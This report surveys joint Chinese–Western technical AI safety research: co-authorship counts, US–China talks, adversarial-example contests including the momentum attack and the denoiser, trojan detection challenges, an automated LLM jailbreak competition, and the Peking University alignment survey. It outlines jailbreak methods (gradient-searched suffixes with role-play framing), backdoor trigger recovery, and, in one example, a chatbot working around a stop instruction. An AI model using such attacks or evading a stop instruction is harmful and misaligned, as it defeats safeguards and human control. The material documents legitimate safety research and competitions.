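# Case studies of joint technical AI safety research between Chinese and Western groups

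## What counts as joint research, and how much of it there is

Technical AI safety research is work in computer science, engineering or mathematics that aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave safely, or to measure whether they do. Policy work on AI, such as drafting laws or comparing national strategies, is a separate field, although some people work in both. Researchers in China and in Western countries do most of their technical safety research separately, but since at least 2017 some have worked together to write surveys of the field, build tests for language models, attack AI systems to find weaknesses, and assess risks in shared reports. Over the same years, the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, came to treat the technology as a contest, and the US government restricted the sale of advanced chips to China.

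### The field and its vocabulary

Alignment means making an AI system act in line with human intentions and values. One widely used technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people read pairs of answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. RLHF makes a model more useful as well as safer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite it in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* because a rival who learns such a safety technique also learns how to build a better product.

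Evaluation is the part of the field that measures AI systems. For example, an evaluator might ask a model several hundred questions about pathogens and have specialists grade the answers, to find out whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Benchmarks that cover more than one danger often carry the label "trustworthiness", which covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. In red-teaming, which is less structured, testers try to make a system fail. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse, perhaps by wrapping the request in a story or translating it into a less common language.

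Robustness is whether a system keeps working when its input is unusual or hostile. Much of the early work dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the model makes a mistake. To attack an image classifier, a researcher computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. A classifier that correctly recognized a dog in the original image may then identify it as something else with high confidence. A common defence is to train the classifier on many such altered images.

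How outsiders access a model affects what they can study. With API access, researchers use a company's model over the internet without having a copy of it, so the company can turn away users from a particular country. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer can't block people from using them after that. Governments and universities add further limits through research security, the rules and reviews meant to stop foreign governments from exploiting research.

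### Who counts as a partner

Joint, or cross-border, research means a project with at least one author at an institution in mainland China or Hong Kong and at least one at a Western institution. The definition uses affiliation because papers list authors' affiliations but not their nationalities.

The rule counts a paper as American research if a Chinese citizen at a university in California writes it with American colleagues. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* describes how heavily US companies and institutions rely on talent from China, so the rule excludes a great deal of contact between the two research communities. It can also count a paper as joint because of one doctoral student from Beijing who spends a year in an American laboratory and lists both addresses.

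This report counts authors at Hong Kong universities on the Chinese side. Some databases list Hong Kong separately from China, so a paper by Hong Kong and Oxford researchers may be a China–UK paper in one dataset and not in another.

The hardest case to classify is the Beijing employee of an American company. The prominent example is Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. In 2015 a team there under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that Bucknall and colleagues credit with greatly advancing deep learning. The laboratory has a Chinese address and an American owner. If its staff write a paper with a university in Illinois, the paper is joint by address. If they write one with Tsinghua University, which is also in Beijing, it is joint only if companies are classified by their headquarters. A paper they write alone has no second institution, even though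 an American company paid for it. The definition above uses the address, which is the better guide to whose laws bind the researcher, although it is the owner who can close the laboratory.

Rivals can also work on the same problem without co-authoring papers. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and "collaboration" for parties that pursue shared goals jointly. "Cooperation" covers both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a common intent for AI but undertook no joint work. Their example of collaboration is a testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes ran together. They concede that scholars have not settled on these meanings, but the distinction is useful here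 because it separates joint research, which is collaboration, from parallel research, in which Chinese and Western groups study the same question or test each other's models separately. Parallel research may amount to coordination if the groups acknowledge a common aim, but often they only read each other's papers.

### The counts

The most recent figures come from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading annual machine learning meeting. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* reported in January 2026 that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 conference had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. The magazine used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to go through the papers. Knight reports in *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* that the 2024 figure was 134 of 4,497.

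Joint papers made up 2.7% of the conference's papers in 2025 (141 of 5,290) and 3.0% in 2024 (134 of 4,497). The number of joint papers rose by seven, about 5%, while the total rose by almost 18%. If the share had stayed at its 2024 level, there would have been about 158 joint papers in 2025, 17 more than there were. That gap is too small to show a decline, particularly because a program sorted the papers, and the rise of seven papers is no better evidence of closer collaboration.

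WIRED calls the 2025 figure of 3% a significant amount of collaboration. For comparison, *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, covers an index of AI papers for the first quarter of 2026. It reports that about 60% of the papers were collaborations across institutions and gives a figure of 29.9% for international ones. Even if the 29.9% is a share of those collaborations only, about 18% of the papers had authors in more than one country. The index and NeurIPS cover different sets of papers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that US-China papers are a modest part of international AI research. They look more modest still given China's large presence at NeurIPS. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), China overtook the United States in papers presented there in 2025, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor.

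The NeurIPS count has larger faults as a measure of safety research than its small numbers. It covers all of machine learning and doesn't show how many of the 141 papers concern safety. The only Western country it includes is the United States, so it leaves out a paper by Peking University and a German institute. It also leaves out papers that appeared at other conferences and those that NeurIPS rejected. According to KrASIA, the conference accepted only 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. A paper with one visiting student from Shanghai counts the same as a two-year project between equal teams.

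Co-authorship also does not capture dependence on the other side's tools. Knight reports that Llama, the family of open-weight models from the American company Meta, featured in 106 of the Chinese papers at the 2025 meeting. That is three-quarters of the number of joint papers, and using Llama required no contact with Meta.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2022 reports a far larger number, 9,660 papers with American and Chinese authors in 2021. The figure is larger mostly because the index covers many kinds of AI publications rather than one selective conference. A paper counts once for each pair of countries among its authors, however many authors each country has. This figure, too, covers AI research in general, not just safety research.

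Only Bucknall and colleagues measure safety research separately. They chart, year by year, the foreign countries whose researchers co-author AI safety papers with Americans. China passed the United Kingdom in 2017 to become the largest foreign partner and remained so in the years that followed. The chart excludes 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the ranking stops before ChatGPT's success had affected the literature and before several of the restrictions on access to models. A paper with both Chinese and British co-authors counts towards both countries, so the national shares overlap. A large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

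Future counts of joint papers may be harder to interpret. In late March 2026, the foundation that runs NeurIPS announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions and trade restrictions, according to The Wire China. Where organizers enforce such a rule, the number of joint papers could fall even if researchers still want to work together.

### Concordia AI and the growth of Chinese safety research

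The fullest accounts of how many potential partners Western safety researchers have in China come from Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that studies AI safety in China, tests models and brings Chinese and foreign specialists together. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, its chief executive, Brian Tse, described a growing community of safety researchers across Chinese universities who share many of their Western counterparts' worries.

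Concordia's activities explain why it is so often involved in contact between the two communities. It publishes an English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and evaluates the safety of advanced models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. A second version of the platform went live at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Concordia's safety forum at the conference featured the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which the UK's AI Security Institute supports as secretariat, lists Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng among its contributors.

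Concordia also counts Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety, meaning the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models. In spring 2024, its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of nearly 15 a month over the previous six months and named 11 key research groups. The July 2026 edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), found around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, and named 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

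The monthly count of Chinese papers rose by nearly 60% from June 2025 to April 2026, and almost quadrupled from early 2024 to April 2026. These figures are a weak basis for a trend, because conference deadlines bunch papers into certain months and the 2024 figure is an average while the later two are single months. Still, timing alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The count includes papers with no Western author, so it cannot show that joint work grew. Together with the nearly flat count at NeurIPS, it is consistent with a Chinese field that is growing mostly on its own.

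Universities probably predominate for financial as well as academic reasons. Nick Corvino argues in a ChinaTalk essay, summarized by EconoTimes, that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" because philanthropy is limited and there are few established full-time posts outside large institutions. The available donation figures do not separate out AI safety, so nobody can yet quantify his claim. If he is right, a Western group looking for a Chinese partner will usually end up at a university or a state-backed laboratory, where the rules on both sides are strictest.

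### Talks between the governments

The US and China have agreed to coordinate on AI, in the sense above, but the announced terms do not provide for joint research. AI first became a summit topic in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. Officials held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two leaders agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. The dialogue then paused for two years, during which the number of joint NeurIPS papers barely changed. It resumed around Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and Concordia AI described Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in talks that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system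 to China*). Within a week the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House called the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council called it "AI". The next exchange was due in November. On 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Trump and Xi met again two days later in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). Bessent gave one concrete point afterwards, that humans should always take part in military decisions that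 use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

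## Robustness competitions: Tsinghua at NIPS 2017 and Chinese teams since

In 2017, six researchers from Tsinghua University won all three tracks of a competition that Google researchers had organized at NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS. They then helped write the paper on its results. This was six years before AI first became a topic at a US-China summit. According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017), the conference was hosting a set of competitions for the first time and accepted five of 23 proposals.

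The 2017 competition was about adversarial examples. Researchers who proposed a defence usually chose the attacks to test it against, so a good result might only mean that nobody had tried the right attack yet. The organizers, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio of Google Brain, wanted the attacks to come from independent teams that had a reason to make them succeed. They regarded this as safety research. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that attackers could use such weaknesses to take control of very powerful AI systems.

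### The rules and the result

In the non-targeted attack track, entrants wrote programs that altered a photograph so that a classifier would give it any wrong label. In the targeted track, the organizers chose which wrong label the classifier should give. Entrants in the defence track wrote classifiers that had to label the altered photographs correctly. The attackers could neither inspect the defences nor test images on them, so they had to design images that fooled classifiers they already had and rely on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one classifier to fool others too.

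A digital image stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. For every batch of 100 images, the organizers randomly chose 4, 8, 12 or 16 as the most a program could change any value. Their software reduced any larger change to that limit. A program had 500 seconds per batch, which kept computing costs down.

Entrants received 1,000 images for practice. After the deadline on 1 October, the organizers ran every attack on 5,000 images that they had kept secret, then ran every defence on the results. An attack earned a point each time a defence mislabelled one of its images or, in the targeted track, gave the chosen label. A defence earned a point for each correct label, and its final score was its share of the possible points:

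$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k)) = y_k\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the set of attacks and $N$ is the number of images. The bracket equals 1 if defence $d$ gives image $I_k$ its correct label $y_k$ after attack $a$ has altered the image, and 0 if not. The Tsinghua team, TSAIL, scored 691,044 of a possible 725,000 points with its defence.

| Track | Final entries | TSAIL | Second place | Organizers' best baseline |
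|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted attack | 91 | 78.2% | 77.7% | 34.6% |
| Targeted attack | 65 | 40.2% | 36.9% | 20.0% |
| Defence | 107 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 77.3% |

These scores are averages. If the organizers had ranked entries by their worst result, TSAIL would have won neither the defence track nor the non-targeted attack track. TSAIL's defence labelled only 11.8% of images correctly against the most effective attack. The defence with the highest worst-case score, 53.6%, came 24th. TSAIL's non-targeted attack fooled one defence only 13.6% of the time, while the runner-up's, by Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile in Sweden, fooled every defence at least 34.1% of the time.

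### The momentum attack

The simplest attack calculates once which way to push each colour value, then moves them all by the full permitted amount. The calculation is often wrong over a distance that large. An attacker can instead take many small steps and recalculate the directions after each one. This almost always fools the classifier used for the calculation, but it tends to exploit oddities of that classifier, so the image often fails to fool other classifiers.

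TSAIL's answer was to keep a running total of the directions from earlier steps, a technique called momentum that was already common in training neural networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, give the update as

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

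$J$ is the classifier's error on the current image $x_t$, whose correct label is $y$. Its gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast the error would rise with each colour value, and dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values puts the gradients from every step on the same scale. $g$ is the running total of these scaled gradients, and $\mu$ sets how much of the old total carries over. The step size $\alpha$ is the permitted change $\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps, so the image can't leave the permitted range. If $\mu$ is 0, the formula reduces to the older method of small steps. The team got its best transfer with $\mu$ at about 1, the value at which $g$ is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far.

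Take one colour value of 100, a limit of 8 and four steps, so that each step moves the value by 2. Suppose the scaled gradients for this value are +5, −2, +3 and −1 in some small unit. (In practice the two methods would meet different gradients once their images diverged.)

| Step | Scaled gradient | Value without momentum | Running total | Value with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | 0 | 100 |
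| 1 | +5 | 102 | +5 | 102 |
| 2 | −2 | 100 | +3 | 104 |
| 3 | +3 | 102 | +6 | 106 |
| 4 | −1 | 100 | +5 | 108 |

The value ends where it began without momentum, but momentum moves it to 108, the edge of the permitted range, which is a change of about 3% of the brightness scale.

Adding momentum made the attacks transfer much better. Dong and colleagues built attacks on the classifier Inception v3 and tested them on its successor, Inception v4. A single large step fooled the newer classifier 28.2% of the time, small steps without momentum 22.8%, and small steps with momentum 48.8%. Both small-step methods fooled Inception v3 every time. The team explains that momentum keeps the steps in a steadier direction, which carries the image past small regions where only one classifier makes a mistake.

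For the non-targeted track, TSAIL also attacked eight classifiers at once by combining their raw scores for each label. The team reasoned that an image that fools many known classifiers will probably fool an unknown one. Targeted attacks did not transfer to other models at all in the team's tests, so it aimed its targeted entry at several widely used public models. Its score of 40.2% was probably due in large part to defenders having built on those models.

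### The denoiser

For the defence track, TSAIL trained a second network, a denoiser, to clean each image before it reached the classifier. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first tried the obvious training method, which penalizes pixel-by-pixel differences between the cleaned image and the original. Attacks with a limit of 16 had cut Inception v3's accuracy from 76.7% to 14.4%. With the pixel-trained denoiser, accuracy was 13.8%, even though the cleaned images were much closer to the originals. The small remaining errors grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until, near the top, they were almost as large as those from an uncleaned image.

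So the team moved the penalty to the top of the classifier:

$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $\hat{x}$ the cleaned version of the attacked one, and $f_l$ the classifier's output at layer $l$. In training, the denoiser estimates what the attack added and subtracts it. The fixed classifier then processes both the cleaned image and the original, and training adjusts the denoiser to shrink the difference between their features at layer $l$. This requires no labeled photographs. With $l$ set to the last convolutional layer, close to where the classifier turns features into a label, accuracy in the same test rose to 67.4% and stayed at 76.1% on unaltered photographs. A close variant left more noise in the pixels than the attack had added, because it had learned to make changes of its own that made the image easier to classify. The competition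 entry gave each of four classifiers its own denoiser and averaged the classifiers' outputs.

In all these tests, the attacker might know the classifier but did not know that a denoiser stood in front of it. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) drops that assumption. A standard attack that computed gradients through the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. The defence had been the best of 107 when its design was secret, but it failed against an attacker who could use the team's published code. Kurakin and colleagues themselves note that defences which clean the input fail against an informed attacker.

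### From contestants to co-authors

The paper on the results has 23 authors, with six at Tsinghua, three at Google Brain and the rest at Johns Hopkins, Yale, Microsoft, Sony and elsewhere, so it is joint research by the definition used here. The joint paper was planned from early on, since NIPS had told organizers and participants that it would invite them to contribute to a book. Three TSAIL members also spoke at the conference session (programme in Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017, *Competition I*).

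Co-authorship here involved less shared work than usual. The teams developed their programs separately, in competition, and each described its own method in its own section of the paper. Together they produced the measurement of how well the programs performed. TSAIL's 95.3% is meaningful because other people wrote most of the attacks used to test its defense, and a team working alone can't get that kind of test.

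The contest offered no prize money, while others in the same track offered up to $10,000 or NVIDIA hardware. The best entrants got to give a talk or present a poster at the conference. Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, hosted the website and leaderboard, and the organizers ran the final round on 100 Google Cloud machines. TSAIL had separate funding for its research. Both of its papers on the winning methods list support from China's National Natural Science Foundation, a Beijing city fund, a Tsinghua institute and an NVIDIA programme, and partial funding from Microsoft Research Asia and a joint Tsinghua-Intel institute.

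American companies were therefore supporting the Chinese winners outside the contest as well. Neither method paper has a Google author, but the momentum paper has a co-author at Intel Labs China, which, like Microsoft Research Asia, is American-owned and based in China. The runner-up in the defence track was iyswim, a team from Johns Hopkins and several companies. One member, Jianyu Wang, worked at Baidu Research USA, the American laboratory of a Chinese company.

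### The sequel in Shanghai

A year later, the Chinese organizer GeekPwn, which runs hacking contests in Shanghai, held the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses 2018 with nearly the same rules as the Google contest. Kurakin and Goodfellow directed it with Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. TechNode's *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018), an article that GeekPwn sponsored, also names Zhu Jun of Tsinghua among the advisers and judges. Zhu supervised the TSAIL team, which entered again. Most of the ranking came from running programs against each other, so this conflict of interest was less serious than it would have been in a contest decided by judges' opinions.

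This time the competition offered prize money, $100,000 in total, and GeekPwn (2018) published the results. A team that included an intern at Borealis AI and a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, won both attack tracks and $38,000. TSAIL finished in the top three in every track, earning $24,000 at the published rates. A team from Johns Hopkins and Facebook won the defence prize. Its members included Cihang Xie, from the 2017 runner-up team, and Kaiming He, who had led the work on residual networks at Microsoft Research Asia. At a live event in Shanghai, Xie and a Facebook colleague altered a picture of the Chinese host so that Amazon's celebrity recognition service identified him as Arnold Schwarzenegger.

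The organizers had also dealt with the weakness of the 2017 scoring. A defence now got credit for an image only if it withstood every attack on it, and attacks could change each colour value by up to 32, twice the earlier maximum. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that the winning defence scored 50.6% against 48 attacks under these rules. That is lower than TSAIL's 95.3% the year before, but a better measure of what a determined attacker could do.

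### Backdoors, language models and agents

Later contests covered other weaknesses, including backdoors. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. American researchers ran the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS in 2022. Yao Tang, a co-author of the report on it, *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), lists an address at Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Tang probably joined the paper by doing well in the contest, which was the practice a year later. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that they were invited to join the joint paper because they won a track.

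The 2023 edition turned to language models. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), contestants had to find the triggers for thousands of trojans in a single model. A separate red-teaming track required them to make a model misbehave in specified ways. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants in one trojan subtrack and 121 in the other, with a $30,000 reward.

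*CLAS 2024* (Xiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the Competition for LLM and Agent Safety, a 2024 contest covering language models and agents, the systems that use such models to carry out tasks. Its organizers came from the University of Illinois, Berkeley and other American universities, and its sponsors included NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. VIPL (2025), a state laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports that its five-person team won the track on recovering backdoor triggers, finishing 12.1% ahead of the runner-up on the main measure. The team combined a gradient-guided search with jailbreaks and tests of whether a text was in the model's training data.

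Singapore's Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs came closest to repeating the 2017 arrangement. In its first track, in 2024, teams wrote programs to jailbreak language models automatically. Singapore International Cyber Week's *2024 Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs (Track 1)* (2024) reports that 111 teams took part and 32 beat the baseline. The organizers compiled 85 harmful behaviours and tested each program partly on models whose identity they kept secret, so the outcome again depended on how well attacks transferred between models. They ranked teams by the harmonic mean of their success rates, which gives a low score to an attack that works on only one model. For example, rates of 80%, 20% and 50% have an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of about 36%.

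The winning team, DeepAttack, started from a known method that uses gradients to search for a string of characters that gets the model to comply with a harmful request when added to it. The team placed the request inside a fixed role-play scenario, and at each step it tried the five most promising strings instead of relying on the one with the lowest calculated error. Its final harmonic mean was 89.4%. Five human reviewers then checked the leading entries, and their average for DeepAttack was 85.5%, against 84.2% for a team from Singapore's research agency, A\*STAR. The order of these two teams is less certain than the averages suggest, because the reviewers' scores for DeepAttack differed by far more than the 1.3 points separating the teams. One reviewer put DeepAttack's success at 52%, and the other four put it between 91% and 95%.

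Organizers and the top five teams wrote up the contest together, as Google and its winners had done. The Chinese addresses in Jia, Huang and colleagues (2024), *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1*, include Beihang University, Anhui University, Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company RealAI. The author order suggests that DeepAttack was the team from Beihang and Anhui. All the other addresses are in Singapore, so the paper has no Western institution and falls outside joint research as defined here. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore announced in *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure Large Language Models (LLMs) Track 1* (2024) that the winning solutions would be used to strengthen the country's own cybersecurity.

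The second track ran in January and February 2025 and reversed the task. Entrants had to protect three language models by changing only the prompts, not the models' parameters. AI Singapore opened the track, part of its *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs*, to anyone worldwide aged 18 or over, in teams of up to six. The prizes were $40,000, $20,000 and $10,000, and each of the top five teams could also claim $2,000 to send one member to the ceremony.

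Some contests list winners by user name, which makes it impossible to tell whether Chinese researchers took part. The UK's AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan listed winners this way in a red-teaming challenge for AI agents, with names such as "zardav" and "Bob1". A count of joint work by affiliation would miss anyone who entered such a contest from Beijing.

### What a contest asks of its participants

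The 2017 contest lasted three months and required entrants to submit a program that ran within the time limit. TSAIL needed no agreement with Google over money, staff or ownership of the results, and neither side had to give the other access to its internal systems. The organizers ran every submission in an isolated container in case the code was malicious, so they did not have to trust the entrants. A project lasting several years needs most of these things settled in advance, and universities and governments can object to any of them.

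A contest needs a question whose answers can be scored. It is easy to check whether a classifier has mislabelled a dog, but much harder to agree on whether a language model has really given harmful help, as the Singapore reviewers show. Many questions in alignment have no usable score. This limits contests to a fairly narrow part of safety research, mostly attacks and defences.

Payment can be an obstacle even when entry is open. The organizers of a small contest on the privacy of language models warned that they could not send prize money to China or eight other countries, either because of US limits on transfers or because local rules made it hard to receive money from US nonprofits. A Chinese team could still have competed for the ranking, and the top prize was only $600. For academics, the ranking and the paper may well matter more than the money, as they evidently did in 2017.

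The clearest sign that the 2017 contest led to further cooperation is the Shanghai sequel, where Kurakin, Goodfellow and Zhu all had official roles. There is much less evidence that contestants and organizers went on to do research together. Methods spread more easily than partnerships. Google's contest required entrants to publish their code, so teams in 2018 could start from the previous year's winning programs. A researcher in California could improve on Tsinghua's attack, or break its defence, without contacting its team. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018) set a similar condition for the final scoring.

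## The Peking University alignment survey

On 30 October 2023, a group led from Peking University released a survey that tried to cover the whole of alignment. Survey co-authors must agree on what belongs to the field and how its parts fit together, whereas entrants in the 2017 contest could work separately because the scoring rule defined success. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a field whose members share a goal but not a method, which makes it hard for newcomers to get started. The survey was meant to help them.

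The group posted a sixth version of the paper in April 2025. The peer-reviewed journal ACM Computing Surveys then published it with a print date of April 2026, two and a half years after the first release.

### Who wrote it

The fourth version has 24 authors. Sixteen list Peking University as their affiliation, two the University of Cambridge, two the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), one Carnegie Mellon University and one the University of Southern California. Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI are listed without an affiliation. The paper counts as joint research by the definition used here because four authors have Western affiliations, but it is mainly a Peking University project.

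The addresses are only a rough guide to where these people worked. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* lists three co-authors from its own organization, including Yawen Duan, who has a Cambridge address in the paper. It also describes Gao Wen as director of Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhu Song-Chun as dean of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, but neither institution is included in the affiliation count. Guo Yike, another senior co-author, was provost of HKUST.

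Students led the work. Jiaming Ji, Tianyi Qiu, Boyuan Chen, Borong Zhang, Hantao Lou and Kaile Wang are the first six authors, and the project's GitHub page lists them as its contacts. The professors come last in the author list, among them Yang Yaodong, who directs the university's PAIR Lab.

The team changed slightly between versions. The citation on the GitHub page has 25 names, including Yingshan Lei. In the fourth version, the authors thank Lei for comments, so Lei was apparently no longer an author.

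The survey thanks seven other people for comments, most of them in the West, including David Krueger, Anca Dragan and Stephen Casper. Some of these readers were checking descriptions of their own research. The survey draws on work Krueger led on AI systems that change the data they later receive, and on a long critique of RLHF led by Casper. This made them well placed to catch mistakes, but less able to judge whether the survey gave their work too much space.

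The fourth version's acknowledgements list no funder. A survey requires little besides its authors' time, since nobody has to train a large model or pay thousands of testers. Peking University probably supported most of that time, because it employed or enrolled two-thirds of the authors. The project also didn't need any partner to share data, code or model access.

The authors announced the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where many Western alignment researchers publish. In the post, also titled *AI Alignment*, they say they relied mainly on academic references but included some forum posts, and they ask readers to report omissions and errors. The forum posts matter because a good deal of Western thinking about alignment first appeared on blogs and was never published in a journal. The authors do not say there how they divided the writing, so it is unclear how much of the text the foreign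 co-authors contributed.

### Four objectives

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of alignment. Ji and colleagues break the goal into four properties, abbreviated as RICE. The chatbot examples in this table are illustrations.

| Objective | What it requires | How a chatbot could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The system works reliably in varied conditions and under attack | It refuses a harmful request but complies when the user frames it as fiction |
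| Interpretability | People can understand its reasoning, and it does not conceal that reasoning | It gives a plausible explanation that played no part in its answer |
| Controllability | People can direct it, correct it and shut it down | It works around an instruction to stop a task |
| Ethicality | It respects moral standards and social norms | It gives worse advice to one ethnic group |

The authors treat the four objectives as intermediate aims that serve alignment. They compare their list with an older standard for language models, "helpful, honest and harmless", which they find too narrow because it leaves out control and robustness. They also chart which objectives each line of research serves. RLHF, for example, mainly serves controllability and ethicality, helps somewhat with robustness and does nothing for interpretability. The chart is less useful for governance, where they rate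 every approach as serving all four objectives equally.

Ethicality is the hardest of the four to define. The group defines it partly as adherence to "global moral standards", but concedes elsewhere that modern societies lack a single standard and that cultures can differ greatly. It looks for common ground in social psychology, including Shalom Schwartz's surveys in 20 countries, which identified ten widely recognized values, but warns that such findings may not hold in other times and places. It also considers asking a representative sample of the world's people what AI should do, but a third of the world's population had no internet access at the time, and people disagree in any case. Ethicality was an obvious subject for disagreement in a team with members in Beijing, Hong Kong, Britain and the United States, and the group sets out the options without choosing among them.

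Some dangers fall outside the framework. If a chatbot helps a terrorist make a weapon, it has done what its user intended and could be called aligned with that user. The survey therefore puts malicious use at the edge of alignment but well within AI safety. It does the same with races between developers, in which each company cuts safety work because it fears that its rivals will.

### A chatbot in the alignment cycle

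The survey's main idea is a cycle with two halves. In forward alignment, developers train a system to meet a set of requirements. This half covers learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. In backward alignment, developers and outsiders gather evidence about whether the system meets the requirements (assurance), make rules for its use (governance), and revise the requirements for the next round of training.

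To illustrate the steps in the survey, suppose a company wants a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The company first writes its requirements: the chatbot must give correct doses, refuse to help anyone poison another person, and admit when it does not know. Staff then write good answers to sample questions, and the company trains a general language model to imitate those answers.

Next comes RLHF. The company uses annotators' choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score $r$. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability that people will prefer the first answer:

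$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers. If the answers score 2 and 1, people should prefer the first about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the reward model's probability for the annotator's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second, so less probable choices change the model more.

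The company then adjusts the chatbot, $\pi$, to maximize

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretrain}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the score. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the chatbot for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, the model that imitated the staff's answers. The last term, weighted by $\eta$, rewards the chatbot for still predicting text from its original training data, which helps it keep its general abilities.

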